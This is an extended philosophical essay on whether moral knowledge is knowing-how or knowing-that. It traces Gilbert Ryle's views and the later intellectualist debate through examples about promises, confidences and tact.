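# Moral knowledge as knowing-how versus knowing-that

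## Two kinds of knowledge, and what moral know-how might be

A person can know that something is so, such as that Turin is in Italy, or know how to do something, such as swim or run a meeting. Moral knowledge might be either. On one view, a good person knows certain truths, such as that lying harms trust, that a promise binds, and that the sick need company. On another, she has mastered something, as a cook has, and shows it in how she treats people. Gilbert Ryle gave the distinction its modern form in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), an address to the Aristotelian Society, and for a time he counted moral knowledge as mastery. In *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How*, Dougherty (2020) argues that the ancient question of whether virtue is a kind of knowledge drew Ryle to the subject at least as strongly as his better-known quarrel with Descartes did.

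Ryle asked his audience to imagine a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, tactical maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent accepts and memorises them all and can recite the correct one on demand, but he may still play stupidly. Ryle concluded that no set of truths would make the stupid player clever merely because someone had told them to him.

One may object that the stupid player has only learnt the maxims by heart, and that he would make the right move if he seriously thought about the relevant maxim at the relevant moment. Ryle replied that a stupid player is unlikely to think of the maxim when he needs it. Even if he happens to think of it, he may not see that it fits the position, or how to apply it. The example is persuasive, but it assumes that the clever player has told him everything he could. Strong players may know many truths about particular positions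 (with the pawns like this, that knight is useless) that they would never think to pass on as maxims. An opponent of Ryle can say that the stupid player doesn't know these truths.

A hospital visitor might be able to recite what kindness to the sick requires: letting the patient choose the subject, not answering his troubles with her own, and leaving before he tires. She believes all of it, but at the bedside she talks over him, responds to his fear with a story about her cousin's operation, and stays an hour too long. She closely resembles the chess player, because she wants to do well and seems to lack something other than information. A second visitor knows the same list and uses it to work out what will hurt the patient. He is a poor match for the chess player, who is trying to win, because his fault may lie in what he wants rather than in anything he fails to know.

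### Knowledge-that, knowledge-how, ability and disposition

Knowledge-that is knowledge of a truth, such as that lying harms trust or that the last train leaves at eleven. Knowledge-how is what someone has when they know how to do something, such as swim, argue or console a friend. This definition deliberately leaves open what exactly they have, because that is in dispute. Navarro (2021) observes in *Knowing how to* that, on the surface, knowledge-that seems to relate a person to a true proposition (roughly, what a declarative sentence states), while knowledge-how seems to relate a person to a type of action.

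It seems easy to have one of these kinds of knowledge without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of an instructor who points to a swimmer and correctly tells a beginner that this is a way he could swim too. The beginner believes her and now knows a truth that answers the question of how he could swim, but he may still drown if somebody throws him into the pool.

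An ability is a power to succeed at something when one tries. A person can have an ability without ever using it, as a woman may be able to keep a secret even if nobody has ever confided in her. A disposition is a tendency to act, feel or judge in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as to get angry when somebody bullies a waiter. Either can occur without the other. One man may be able to console people but seldom try, while another tries to console everyone he sees in tears but does it badly.

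Cath (2019), in *Knowing How*, divides the traditional view that philosophers drew from Ryle into two claims: knowledge-how is not any kind of knowledge-that, and it is some kind of ability or complex disposition. One can accept the first claim and doubt the second, and a case of Katherine Hawley's that Cath discusses gives some reason for doubt. Susie wants to annoy Joe and succeeds whenever she tries. She thinks her smoking annoys him, but he minds only the way she taps her cigarette packet as she smokes. Susie has the ability to annoy Joe, but she does not seem to know how to annoy him. Similar moral cases are easy to construct. A man whose visits cheer his widowed neighbour may credit his advice, when it is his dog that cheers her. If ability is not enough, knowledge-how seems to require some grasp of what one is doing, which leaves room to argue that it is knowledge-that after all.

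Ordinary speech does not settle whether a piece of knowledge is knowing-how or knowing-that. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, Julia Tanney describes her puppy, who has learnt to sit on command. We can say that he knows how to sit when she tells him to, or that he knows that he should, and mean the same thing. On her reading, Ryle gave the two phrases a technical sense to contrast acting intelligently with considering instructions beforehand. Moral talk is just as loose, since "she knows better than to say that" could describe either kind of knowledge.

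Knowledge-that and knowledge-how may not be the only kinds of knowledge. Introductory courses usually add acquaintance, the knowledge one has of one's mother or friends. According to *‘An Inculcated Caring’* (2022), a chapter on Ryle's view of moral knowledge, Ryle himself did not think that knowledge-that and knowledge-how were the only kinds.

### Two senses of "intellectualism"

The word "intellectualism" has changed its meaning since Ryle used it. He meant the doctrine that intelligence is a special faculty exercised in considering propositions, and that anything else a person does is intelligent only if such thinking accompanies and guides it. On this doctrine, a tactful friend is tactful because she first considers some truth about what tact requires and then acts on it. Ryle held instead that acting intelligently is doing one thing in a certain manner, and he pointed out that dancing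 gracefully, for example, takes no extra movements.

Philosophers now mostly use "intellectualism" for the claim that knowledge-how is a kind of knowledge-that. In its simplest form, the claim is that someone knows how to do a thing when she knows, of some way of doing it, that it is a way for her to do it. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended a more elaborate version in 2001. The claim doesn't require her to think about the way before she uses it. Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, quotes an example from Carl Ginet in which a man leaving a room automatically turns the knob and pushes the door. He acts on his knowledge that this will open it, without formulating that proposition in his mind or out loud. If knowledge-that can work this way for doors, it presumably can for tact. One may then hold that a tactful friend's know-how is knowledge of truths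 while denying that she goes over those truths first.

Ryle rejected both views, and in the same address he said he would prove that knowledge-how cannot be defined in terms of knowledge-that. Philosophers disagree about whether his objections to the doctrine of prior thinking also damage the newer claim, and Small believes that its defenders have faced too little criticism. A person may know several ways of opening a door, including kicking it hard near the knob, and know that each would work. That knowledge does not explain why she sensibly chooses to turn the knob, or why she turns it gently enough not to rip it off.

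The worry is more serious in moral cases, since someone who has to break bad news usually knows many ways to do it, and most of the skill lies in choosing one and carrying it out well. An intellectualist can answer that there is a further truth about which way suits the occasion, and that the skilled person knows it. This explains the choice better than the execution. Small points out that a way of acting is always general, whereas an actual performance is specific in every detail. It is hard to believe that anyone knows in advance a truth detailed enough to cover, for example, how long to pause before the last word.

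### Three things "moral know-how" may name

Writers who call moral knowledge a skill do not all mean the same thing. Dall'Agnol (2016) argues that knowing-how is the best model for moral knowledge and ties it to a capacity for following the right normative standards. *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* distinguishes two conceptions of the moral expert: someone who knows or understands moral issues better, such as a moral philosopher or an ethics consultant, and someone who consistently acts well. "Moral know-how" may therefore mean the ability to tell right from wrong in a particular case, the ability to apply a principle one accepts, or knowledge of how to behave well, and a person may have one of these without the others.

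Suppose Tom has spent four years on a novel and plans to quit his job on the strength of it. The novel is poor. A week before he hands in his notice, he asks his friends what they think.

Clara sees at once that somebody must tell him before he resigns, that it should be one of his friends, and that it should not happen at his birthday dinner. She is right on every point, though she did not reason from a principle and could not say what any principle of honesty requires of her here. She can tell right from wrong in this case, but she cannot act on her judgment well. When the moment comes, she is so flustered that she blurts it out and leaves.

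Ben accepts the principle that one should never deceive a friend, and he is good at working out what it requires. He notices that calling the book "promising" would deceive Tom, even if the word is not strictly false, because Tom would take it as encouragement to resign. So Ben tells him the truth at the birthday dinner, in front of Tom's parents. He has misjudged the case, even though he applied his principle correctly, because honesty was not the only thing that mattered.

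When Ben telephones Dora for advice, she says that it would be best to keep out of it, and she can offer only a platitude about honesty between friends. But she does everything well when she sits with Tom the next day. She asks what he hopes the book will do for him, learns how much depends on it, tells him plainly that it is not ready, and stays for the evening.

One could object that Dora can tell right from wrong after all, since she did the right thing when it counted, and not by accident. Her conduct may contain a judgement that she failed to make on the telephone. But a judgement that appears only in conduct is an odd example of knowing a truth, and intellectualists and their opponents disagree about whether to count it as one.

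Adam Morton (2006), in *Moral Incompetence*, gives a fuller example of conduct that goes wrong even though the principle and the verdict are both sound. Ruth, a professor, has chaired the oral examination of a graduate student, Sam. The committee passes him with some hesitation and agrees that he is not well suited to research. Morton stipulates that Ruth is right to tell Sam this and has a duty to do it as kindly as possible. She tells him most of the committee think he lacks what it takes. Seeing his distress, she assures him of strong letters for law school. Then she remembers she has a class to teach and offers him an appointment the following week. Sam falls into a dangerous depression. Morton supposes that such things keep happening to Ruth, since a single incident would prove little. She never manages to convey the warmth she intends, and she is too confident of her intentions to take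 much note of the results.

Morton counts this as a moral fault and not mere awkwardness, because Ruth oversteps her social capacities particularly when she has to balance a person's interests against an institutional duty. He compares moral competence to riding a unicycle, which takes some workable combination of balance, coordination, timing and strength, and which some people who can walk a tightrope can't do. Neither requires a special faculty. The comparison suits those who think of moral competence as know-how, but Morton's diagnosis also leaves room for knowing-that. He remarks that if Ruth had known how little her attempts at tact succeed, she might have considered alternatives, such as first consulting colleagues who knew Sam better. So there is at least one truth she doesn't know. Learning it might correct the fault, or it might only make her anxious without making her more tactful.

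### Whether any of this is more than knowing truths

Clara concludes that Tom ought to hear the news before he resigns, and if she knows anything here, she knows that truth. If her case also involves know-how, it is her ability to reach such verdicts. Ryle thought all inquiry was like this. On his account, a scientist is primarily someone who knows how to decide certain sorts of questions, and only secondarily someone who has discovered facts. Ben can get from an accepted maxim to the move it recommends, which the stupid chess player cannot do. Dora's accomplishment may not be knowledge of any kind, because someone who knows everything relevant can still act badly through cowardice, spite or exhaustion.

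An intellectualist can therefore explain in several ways why someone recites the principles and behaves badly. The person may have the words without the knowledge, she may lack some further, more particular truth, or what she lacks may not be knowledge at all. To win the argument, an anti-intellectualist needs a case in which none of these explanations is believable.

Much in moral education depends on who is right. A teacher can convey a truth in a sentence if the pupil understands and believes it. But Ryle held that pupils learn methods through exercises, corrected by criticism and inspired by examples and precepts, and he thought this solved Socrates' puzzle about why nobody can simply impart human excellence. If Ryle is right, more lectures on kindness will do little to improve the hospital visitor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gregory Vlastos used the distinction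 against Socrates, arguing that Socrates came to believe that virtue is knowledge because he had overlooked the difference between knowing how and knowing that.

Whether moral know-how is knowledge of truths does not settle whether anyone can usefully put it into words. Stanley, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, imagines a punch-drunk boxer who can convey how he fights left-handers only by acting it out and saying that this is the way he does it. On Stanley's view the boxer knows a truth, but a reader who had only his words would learn very little. Dora may know a truth of that sort about how to tell Tom. Ryle denied that knowledge-how is knowledge of truths, but he held that principles of some kind govern every skilled performance and that one can always, in principle, state why a skilled person tends to succeed. On his view, an observer might write down a good deal of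 what Dora did, and a reader might learn all of it and still handle Tom badly.

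## Ryle's claim that moral knowledge is knowing how to behave

Five years before his address to the Aristotelian Society, Ryle (1940) tried to explain in *Conscience and Moral Convictions* why people have pangs of conscience only about their own wrongdoing. A woman may be as sure that her brother ought not to have read his daughter's diary as she would be if she had read it herself, but only her own snooping could give her a pang of conscience. According to Dougherty, Ryle had always assumed that a pang of conscience simply expresses one's conviction that an act is wrong. If that were so, people would also have pangs about other people's wrongdoing.

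Ryle answered that a person can have a principle academically or operatively. Dougherty finds five tests in Ryle's paper. Suppose the principle is that one should keep confidences, and the person is an office worker called Alan.

1. He states the principle regularly, when it is relevant, and without hesitation. Alan does so whenever colleagues wonder whether to pass on a secret.
2. He says other things just as readily that presuppose the principle. Alan remarks that a colleague should have asked before she repeated the story of somebody's divorce.
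3. He is ready or eager to persuade others of the principle and to dissuade them from breaking it. Alan takes the colleague aside and urges her to stop.
4. He acts on the principle regularly, when it is relevant, and without hesitation. Alan hears about a second divorce and keeps quiet, though the story would make him the centre of attention at dinner.
5. He feels guilty when he fails, and resolves to do better. Alan lets the story slip after some wine, sleeps badly and apologises.

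If Alan passes only tests 1 and 2, he knows the principle academically, as part of what Ryle called his intellectual furniture. Passing test 3 shows that he respects or admires it, which Ryle placed between academic and operative knowledge. Passing tests 4 and 5 shows that he knows it operatively, which Ryle thought was the only way to know it properly. Similarly, Ryle said that a man shows he knows etiquette by his manners at a party, not by quoting a handbook.

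Ryle meant this to solve the puzzle about conscience. In his view, a conviction may express either academic or operative knowledge, but a pang of conscience expresses only operative knowledge, which is one's own readiness to act in a certain way. Ryle argued that nobody can have a pang about other people's conduct, just as nobody can be skilled in other people's swimming. The woman can still feel a pang about her own response to her brother, for instance if she laughed when he told her about the diary.

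The comparison is not entirely convincing. Ryle also said that someone who properly knows the rules of grammar winces at other people's mistakes. If that reaction is part of operative knowledge of grammar, operative knowledge of a moral principle should include a similar one, and it seems to, since people feel indignant when a friend betrays a secret. Perhaps we just don't call that indignation conscience, in which case the puzzle is mostly about the words "conscience" and "guilt". The distinction between reciting a principle and living by it is still a good one.

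The tests also don't establish as much as Ryle wanted. A gang member who believes that he must avenge every insult could pass all five. Dougherty notes that Ryle used "knowledge" and "conviction" interchangeably in this paper, and the tests seem to be about what it takes to hold a principle, whether or not it is true. A person can also pass one of tests 4 and 5 and fail the other. A gossip may break every confidence and be sincerely ashamed each time, and it seems wrong to class him with people who merely recite the principle.

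### Behaving well and giving advice

In 1940 Ryle distinguished two ways of having the same principle. Dougherty points out that by 1945 Ryle also distinguished two kinds of thing a person can know, truths and ways or methods of doing things. The address lists knowing how to behave at funerals beside knowing how to make good jokes and conduct battles. Ryle held that people exercise such knowledge in what they do, and only incidentally in what they say about it. A person shows he knows how to behave by behaving correctly, as a cook shows he knows how to cook by producing good food.

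Some philosophers had described conscience as a faculty that issues commands. Ryle thought this was circular as an account of what a conscientious person knows, because a command such as "keep your friends' secrets" partly describes what people know when they know how to behave, so their knowledge cannot consist in issuing it. He added that people usually state the principles of a practice in the imperative mood, like the recipes in Mrs Beeton's cookery book. Recipes are neither true nor false, so if moral principles are like recipes, there is no point in asking whether we know their truth by intuition or by reasoning.

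This is too quick. "Whisk the egg whites in a clean bowl" is neither true nor false, but it is true that grease stops egg whites from rising, and good cooks usually know it. "It is wrong to betray a confidence" isn't even an imperative, and people assert it, deny it and argue about its exceptions. Ryle considered the suggestion that cooks know general truths about which steps lead to which results, but replied that a man could accept any number of them and still be unable to cook, and that a girl with a flair for cooking might never have considered one. That is a reason to think knowing such truths isn't the same as having the skill, but it doesn't show that there are no moral truths to know.

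Ryle said that advising people about behaviour takes at least three techniques beyond knowing how to behave. The adviser must be able to abstract, to express himself and to impress his listener. A woman who handles her own quarrels gracefully may be unable to help a friend during one, because she can't identify which features of her conduct mattered, can't put them into words, or can't get the friend to take her seriously.

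He also said that a man might give good advice without knowing how to behave. This is harder to fit with the rest of his view. If the three techniques supplement knowing how to behave, this adviser lacks the knowledge they are supposed to supplement, so the content of his advice must come from somewhere else. The obvious suggestion is that he knows many truths about how people ought to treat each other, which would be a kind of moral knowledge that is not knowing how to behave. Ryle could call it academic knowledge and deny that it is the proper kind, but that denial may be hard to justify to a friend who takes the advice and acts well on it.

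### Drill and training

Ryle separated drill from training to argue that knowing how to behave, though it comes from practice, is more than a set of good habits. A trainer can drill a circus seal to perform complicated tricks, and a sergeant drills recruits to march and slope arms in much the same way. Drill produces habits that a person can carry out perfectly without using intelligence. Training a recruit to shoot and read maps, however, requires him to think. He learns what counts as a mistake and how to avoid or correct it, and eventually he can teach himself things that his instructor never taught him.

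Parents do both. A small child who says "thank you" whenever anybody hands her something has been drilled successfully. Some years later she notices that effusive thanks would embarrass a poor relative, or that she sounded grudging on the telephone and ought to write. She has learnt to judge her own performance, which the seal never learns to do. Ryle thought that Aristotle meant this kind of learning when he described how people acquire a good character, and that translators had obscured the point with the word "habituation". Ryle returned to the subject in 1967. According to Dougherty's summary in *Gilbert Ryle*, an annotated guide to the literature, his later view was that nobody has learnt even a simple thing until he can go on in his own way.

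When the girl judges that she sounded grudging, she seems to know a truth about how she sounded. Ryle can accept this, since he held that people must know how to discover truths before they can know any. An intellectualist will say that she could correct herself only because she knew that truth. Neither description is obviously wrong, and the example doesn't favour either.

Ryle said that teachers can inculcate some kinds of knowledge, by training, but cannot impart them, by stating them. He thought this was true of mathematics, philosophy, tactics, scientific method and literary style, and that experts in these subjects can only show what they know, by working well. His list makes the contrast look less sharp than he wanted. A lecturer cannot give students the ability to find proofs by stating it, but she can state theorems, and her students would be worse mathematicians without them. Moral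 education may be similarly mixed. Someone about to visit a woman who has just lost her husband can usefully be told not to say that it was for the best.

### The backslider and the lecture

Ryle believed that his distinction solved two puzzles that go back to Socrates. One concerns the backslider, who knows the moral maxim and still behaves badly. Dougherty explains that Aristotle's solution is ambiguous, because it could mean that the backslider only half knows the maxim, or that he knows it fully but doesn't know some further truth. Ryle's criticism of Aristotle makes sense only on the second reading, because Ryle objects that a further truth would itself need applying, and so on without end. Ryle instead treated the backslider as a special case of somebody who is well informed and still a fool. On Dougherty's reading, such a person knows the relevant truths but doesn't know how to behave.

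This treats the backslider like the stupid chess player, who knows the maxims but can't see how to apply them. Ryle's own example suggests otherwise. He describes persuading himself to smoke less while filling and lighting his pipe. He knows perfectly well how to apply his conclusion, by putting the pipe back in his pocket, but he doesn't do it. Someone may object that he wasn't really convinced. Ryle agrees, and takes this to prove that acting unwisely is not a matter of leaving out a piece of reasoning. He seems to be right about that, but it doesn't follow that the smoker lacks knowledge-how.

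Ryle could say that knowing how to behave includes actually tending to behave well, so the smoker's conduct shows that he lacks this knowledge. This fits someone who backslides every day, but it is less helpful with a kind man who snaps at his mother one evening. A strong chess player who blunders still knows how to play chess, and presumably the man still knows how to behave. But then a lack of knowledge-how does not explain his lapse, which is the kind that most needs explaining.

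The other puzzle is why nobody can teach virtue by lecturing. Ryle answers that virtue is knowledge-how and lectures impart only truths. This answer is more convincing, but it suggests that professional coaches could teach virtue as they teach swimming. Ryle himself raised this objection in 1972.

### Whether good people need maxims

Ryle thought that good people don't guide themselves by maxims and that maxims are for learners. He called them "banisters for toddlers". He also compared principles to spectacles, which people look through and not at. Someone who keeps examining his spectacles is having trouble seeing, and Ryle thought that, similarly, someone who often appeals to principles doesn't know how to act. He concluded that neither saints nor complete sinners consider maxims or feel scruples, because saints have finished learning how to behave and complete sinners haven't started.

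This is plausible for everyday conduct. A man who has to remind himself of the rule about confidences every time his friend's name comes up has not yet mastered discretion. It is less plausible when someone faces an unfamiliar problem. Suppose Helen is very good at keeping secrets. Her friend Paul tells her in confidence that he has had two blackouts and hasn't seen a doctor. A week later she hears that he is going to drive a neighbour's children to the coast. She asks herself what a promise of secrecy is meant to protect, whether it can bind her when other people's children are at risk, and whether she should speak to Paul before speaking to their parents. She is reasoning from principles, as she should.

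Ryle allowed that a generally conscientious man may sometimes be puzzled about what to do, and may then recite maxims to himself. Ryle described this as patching a gap in the man's knowledge-how, and as briefly returning to the adolescent's task of learning how to behave.

Helen does have a gap, since she doesn't know what to do until she has thought about it, but she fills it differently from an adolescent. A fifteen-year-old might think only of loyalty, or only of the danger, or might decide that promises must always be kept. Helen sees which considerations matter and roughly how much, and she works out that she can warn the parents without telling them everything Paul said. She has learnt to do this. Ryle's account of training supports this description better than his remark about adolescents does, because he said that a trained person can teach himself. He also granted that thinking in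 propositions is one way of exercising good judgement. He could therefore say that Helen shows her moral know-how partly in how she reasons from principles, but he would then have to give up his claim that maxims help only the half-trained.

Ryle might reply that everybody is half-trained when the situation is new enough, but that would save his claim only by making it uninteresting. A doctor with thirty years' experience looks things up when she meets a rare disease, and nobody concludes that she is a beginner. Ryle also overlooks a difference between morality and cookery. A chef doesn't owe anyone a justification of his sauce, but Paul is entitled to ask Helen why she broke her word, and she owes him a reason that he could accept, or at least understand.

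Ryle was more persuasive when he said that a person might be bad at advising himself without being a bad man. Helen might persuade herself to keep quiet because Paul is an adult and his health is his own business, yet sense that something is wrong with the argument before she can find the mistake. Ryle thought such a hunch could be correct, but it can also be mistaken. Someone whose parents taught him to distrust foreigners may have the same feeling about a sound argument for trusting one. To find out whether his hunch is correct, he will probably need to put some reasons into words.

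### The "strained phrase" of 1949

Ryle soon became less confident that he should speak of moral knowledge at all. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he said plainly that knowing Latin grammar is knowing how to compose and construe Latin sentences, but he called "moral knowledge" a strained phrase. If anyone must use it, he thought, it means knowing how to act when a problem is not just theoretical or technical. Dougherty takes this as a sign that Ryle doubted whether virtue is a kind of knowledge, and regrets that Ryle didn't explain himself.

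A possible reason appears in another passage that Dougherty quotes from the same book, where Ryle credits Aristotle with seeing that a motive can be too strong or too weak, whereas a competence cannot. Someone can be too eager to please, for example, but not too good at French. If being kind is partly a matter of having the right motives at the right strength, it isn't simply a competence. The historian of philosophy Michael Kremer reads the 1949 remark as an early step towards Ryle's final view that virtue is not knowledge. Dougherty thinks the path was less direct, since Ryle called virtue knowledge again in 1958 and then denied in 1972 that it was.

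Dougherty and Kremer also differ over why Ryle became interested in knowledge-how. The usual explanation is that he wanted to refute Descartes' picture of the mind, which *The Concept of Mind* attacks. Kremer adds that Ryle was entering a decades-old quarrel between "intellectualists", who said that people are at their best when they deliberate, and "anti-intellectualists", who said the same of acting on instinct. The quarrel had become bitter. During the Second World War the political scientist Max Lerner accused the French philosopher Henri Bergson, the most famous defender of instinct, of unconsciously preparing the ground for Hitler. On Kremer's account, Ryle was looking for a position between the two sides, on which an action can be rational even if no reasoning came before it.

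Dougherty accepts much of this history but argues that Ryle's deepest reasons were ethical. Besides the ancient question about virtue, Ryle worried whether philosophers had anything worthwhile to do, since Wittgenstein's early work seemed to show they had no philosophical truths to discover. If a philosopher's knowledge is knowledge of a method, his work can still be worthwhile without such truths.

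The 1940 paper is good evidence for part of this, since it shows that Ryle applied something very like his later distinction to a moral problem before he used it against Descartes. Dougherty also points out that Ryle wrote the 1945 address in a hurry, only a month or so after leaving the army, and so probably fell back on material he knew well. That would explain why he mentions Socrates and Aristotle so often in it. But this suggests only that the ethical questions were familiar to him, and he may have cared more about other things. The worry about philosophy is ethical only in the broad sense that any question about how to spend one's life is, and someone could share it without having any view about whether good people know something that bad people don't.

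## Ryle's regress argument and acting on moral principles

Nora believes that people should keep their promises. While unloading her shopping one day, she tells her neighbour Frank that she'll drive him to his brother's on Saturday if he likes, and he says that would be lovely. On Saturday morning her sister, who has no car, calls. The sister's young son has a high fever and is hard to wake, and an ambulance will take an hour. Nora must decide whether her offer to Frank was a promise and, if it was, whether the child's illness overrides it. She can't answer either question from the principle that people should keep their promises.

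Ryle denied that learning further truths would be enough to make someone who knows a principle apply it intelligently. His main argument is that a theory which explains every intelligent act by an earlier one can't explain how anyone begins to act intelligently. He compared this to a world where nobody can borrow money because nobody has any. Philosophers have drawn several arguments from this idea, and some are much better than others.

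### Considering the principle first

Ryle aimed the argument at the doctrine that prior thinking makes an action intelligent. Suppose Nora handles Saturday well by ringing Frank, apologising, and driving to her sister's. According to the doctrine, she acted intelligently because she first considered the relevant truths. But she could have thought badly, by considering the price of petrol or by thinking so hard about promises that she forgot the child. If her thinking must be intelligent too, the doctrine requires earlier thinking to make it so, and that thinking requires still earlier thinking, without end, so Nora could never act.

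A defender of the doctrine might answer that the earlier thinking need not be intelligent. Cath (2008), in *A Practical Guide to Intellectualism*, believes Ryle can reply that someone who considers the right truth stupidly may still act stupidly. In Cath's view, this defeats the doctrine as a definition of intelligent action. The regress doesn't refute the weaker claim that some thought, intelligent or not, guides every intelligent act, though that claim is hard to believe about a quick joke or a kind word.

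One can also reject the whole doctrine and still think that knowledge-how is a kind of knowledge-that. Stanley and Williamson, who wanted to defend this newer view, therefore reconstructed the argument as an attack on it. In Cath's account, their reconstruction has three premises.

1. Whenever someone does something, she employs her knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something is knowing some truth.
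3. Whenever someone employs her knowledge of a truth, she contemplates that truth.

Suppose that people employ knowledge of how to do something whenever they do it, that this knowledge is knowledge of some truth, and that employing it requires contemplating that truth. When Nora keeps a promise, she employs her knowledge of how to keep it, so she must contemplate some truth. But contemplating that truth is also something she does, so she must employ her knowledge of how to do that and contemplate a further truth, and so on. To keep one promise, she would have to contemplate infinitely many truths. People do keep promises, so at least one premise is false. An anti-intellectualist will reject the premise that knowing how to do something is knowing some truth.

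Stanley and Williamson reject the other two premises instead. People digest food and win lotteries without knowing how to, so it isn't true that someone employs knowledge-how whenever she does something. Nora might do what she promised by accident, if she forgot the promise, saw Frank at the bus stop and offered him a lift to his brother's. Stanley and Williamson think the premise is true only of intentional actions. They challenge the premise about contemplation with Ginet's example of a man who opens a door without thinking about how it opens. Similarly, Nora might pick up her keys at ten on an ordinary Saturday and knock on Frank's door because she knows she promised, without telling herself that she did.

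If people contemplate truths automatically, without noticing, whenever they use them, then contemplation is not an intentional action. It would require no more knowledge-how than digestion does, and the regress would stop. The philosopher Alva Noë replied that people might contemplate truths intentionally but unconsciously. Cath grants that this is possible but sees no reason to believe it happens whenever people use what they know. He seems to be right, and without such a reason this version of the argument fails.

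Ginet's example shows that people can act on a truth without considering it when nothing is in doubt. It is less helpful once Nora's sister has rung, because Nora then has something to consider and could easily consider the wrong thing.

### The will as a go-between

Ryle gave another regress argument, which starts after Nora has considered the principle. On the doctrine he was attacking, considering a principle belongs to theory and picking up the car keys belongs to practice, so something, which philosophers have often called the will, must get her from one to the other. The will must understand the principle to carry out that one rather than another, and it must also be able to move her to act.

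But the doctrine needed a go-between only because it held that nothing could both consider principles and carry them out. The will must then have one part that understands, another that acts, and a third that connects them. The connecting part must both understand and act, so it must be divided in the same way, and so on without end.

This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that understanding and acting are so different, but it has little force against someone who denies it. Nora's knowledge that she promised may itself tend to get her out of her chair. Or she may want to keep her promises, in which case the content of the principle is already part of what she wants, and she needs nothing further to interpret it. Stanley gives this sort of reply in his book *Know How*. As the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains the reply, Ryle wrongly assumed that knowledge of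 facts has no connection to action until somebody applies it.

People sometimes know what they should do and don't do it, like Ryle with his pipe. Positing a will doesn't make this less puzzling, since one can ask why the will didn't do what it understood.

### Knowing how to use what one knows

Cath constructs another version that doesn't mention contemplation. It relies on what he calls the employment premise: if someone employs her knowledge that something is so, she also employs knowledge of how to employ it, and the two states of knowledge are distinct.

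Suppose again that Nora intentionally keeps a promise, and that her knowledge of how to do so is knowledge of some truth. By the employment premise, she also knows how to use that truth. If all knowledge-how is knowledge of truths, then knowing how to use the first truth is knowing a second truth, which she must also know how to use. That takes knowledge of a third truth, and so on. Without the clause about distinct states, the series might repeat the same piece of knowledge, which would be harmless.

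Ryle's regress argument assumes that nobody can use a truth without knowing how to use it. This sounds reasonable given his example of a stupid chess player, who knows the maxims but seems not to know how to use them. But as Cath points out, the example suggests only that people sometimes fail to use a truth because they don't know how. The premise would follow if knowing how to do something were just being able to do it, since anyone who uses a truth, and not by a fluke, is able to use it. Intellectualists reject that account of knowing how, though, and the argument was meant to give them a reason to accept something like it.

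He can also say that using a truth is often more like a reflex than an intentional action. When Nora sees a red light, she brakes. She intends to stop the car, but using her knowledge that the light is red is not a separate intentional action.

Stanley adds that if the regress is a problem for intellectualists, it is equally a problem for Ryle. If people must know how to use the truths they know, presumably they must also know how to use their knowledge-how. Nora would need to know how to use her knowledge of how to keep promises, and then how to use that further knowledge, and so on. Ryle has to say that people can use some knowledge-how directly, without knowing how to use it. But then it is unclear why they can't use some knowledge of truths directly too.

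Weatherson (2016), in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress*, answers on Ryle's behalf that skills are dispositions, and that nothing needs to come between a disposition and its exercise. A string disposed to sound middle C when struck needs only to be struck. This answers Stanley's charge well, but it doesn't give Ryle an advantage, because knowing a truth may also be a disposition. Weatherson agrees that knowledge of truths could in theory stop the regress in the same way, but doubts that it does in practice, because people usually have far too many considerations to go through, and finding the right ones takes skill.

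Ryle himself said that if he could recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but couldn't use it to work out how far a village on the way is from Oxford, he would no longer really know the distance. He concluded that knowing a truth involves knowing how to use it. This helps his opponents because, if it is true, it casts doubt on the employment premise, which requires that knowing a truth and knowing how to use it always be distinct states. Cath, in *Regarding a Regress*, concludes that none of the regress arguments he considers, including Ryle's, refutes intellectualism.

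### Adding more principles

In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a dialogue in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't accept the conclusion, however many further premises Achilles persuades him to grant. Ryle retold it about a dull pupil. The same problem arises with a promise. Suppose Nora accepts that people should keep their promises, and that she has promised to drive Frank, but fails to see that she should drive him. A friend tells her that if those two things are true, then she should drive Frank. Nora agrees, but still doesn't draw the conclusion. The friend then tells her that if all three things are true, she should drive Frank, and Nora agrees with that too. The friend could go on forever, and Nora would gain more true beliefs without getting any closer to the conclusion. Ryle inferred that knowing a rule of inference is being able to get from some truths to others,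 not knowing an extra truth.

Stanley replies that someone like this doesn't understand what she has accepted. On his view, part of understanding "if" is being ready to draw such conclusions, so Nora doesn't know the truths her friend thinks he has taught her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply depends on a controversial theory of meaning, which Williamson himself has criticised. An intellectualist might say instead that Nora knows the rule but does not think of it in a suitably practical way.

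Stanley's reply is plausible about "if", since it is hard to imagine what someone who never drew such conclusions would mean by the word. It is less plausible about Nora's question, which is whether she made a promise at all. Suppose she consults the principle that a serious offer becomes a promise when the other person accepts it. She must then decide whether her offer was serious. She may turn to a further principle, that an offer is serious if the hearer can reasonably rely on it, but then she must decide whether Frank could reasonably rely on something she said while carrying a bag of potatoes. These principles may well help her, but people who understand the word "promise" perfectly could still disagree about whether she made one.

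The same is true of the emergency. She may accept that saving a life takes priority over keeping a promise, but not know whether this child's life is in danger, or whether one of her sister's neighbours could get him to hospital sooner. Cath quotes Ryle's remark in *The Concept of Mind* that a maxim is always somewhat general and can't fit every detail of a particular case.

An intellectualist can agree with all this. If Nora sees that her remark was a promise, she knows a truth about that remark. But she can't reach that truth by collecting principles, because at some point she has to judge the remark itself. Ryle considered the suggestion that virtuous people know the rules of right conduct "implicitly", without having formulated them. He replied that someone might know any number of rules in that way and still act foolishly.

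### What comes to mind

Stanley and Williamson answered the contemplation regress by restricting its first premise to intentional actions. Weatherson tries to revive Ryle's argument by pointing out that people can do things intelligently or stupidly without intending to. He borrows an example from Angela Smith, who says that one can deserve blame for forgetting a friend's birthday, though people rarely decide to forget. In another example, a friend asks Suzy whether a party will go well. Parties usually go badly when Jack comes, and he is on the guest list, but Suzy remembers that he is away in Ohio. It was clever of her to think of this, and it would have been silly to wonder whether aliens might invade.

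While Nora's sister is talking, it may occur to Nora that Frank probably has his coat on already and is standing at his window. She doesn't decide to think of this, but she is being thoughtful if it occurs to her and may be thoughtless if it doesn't.

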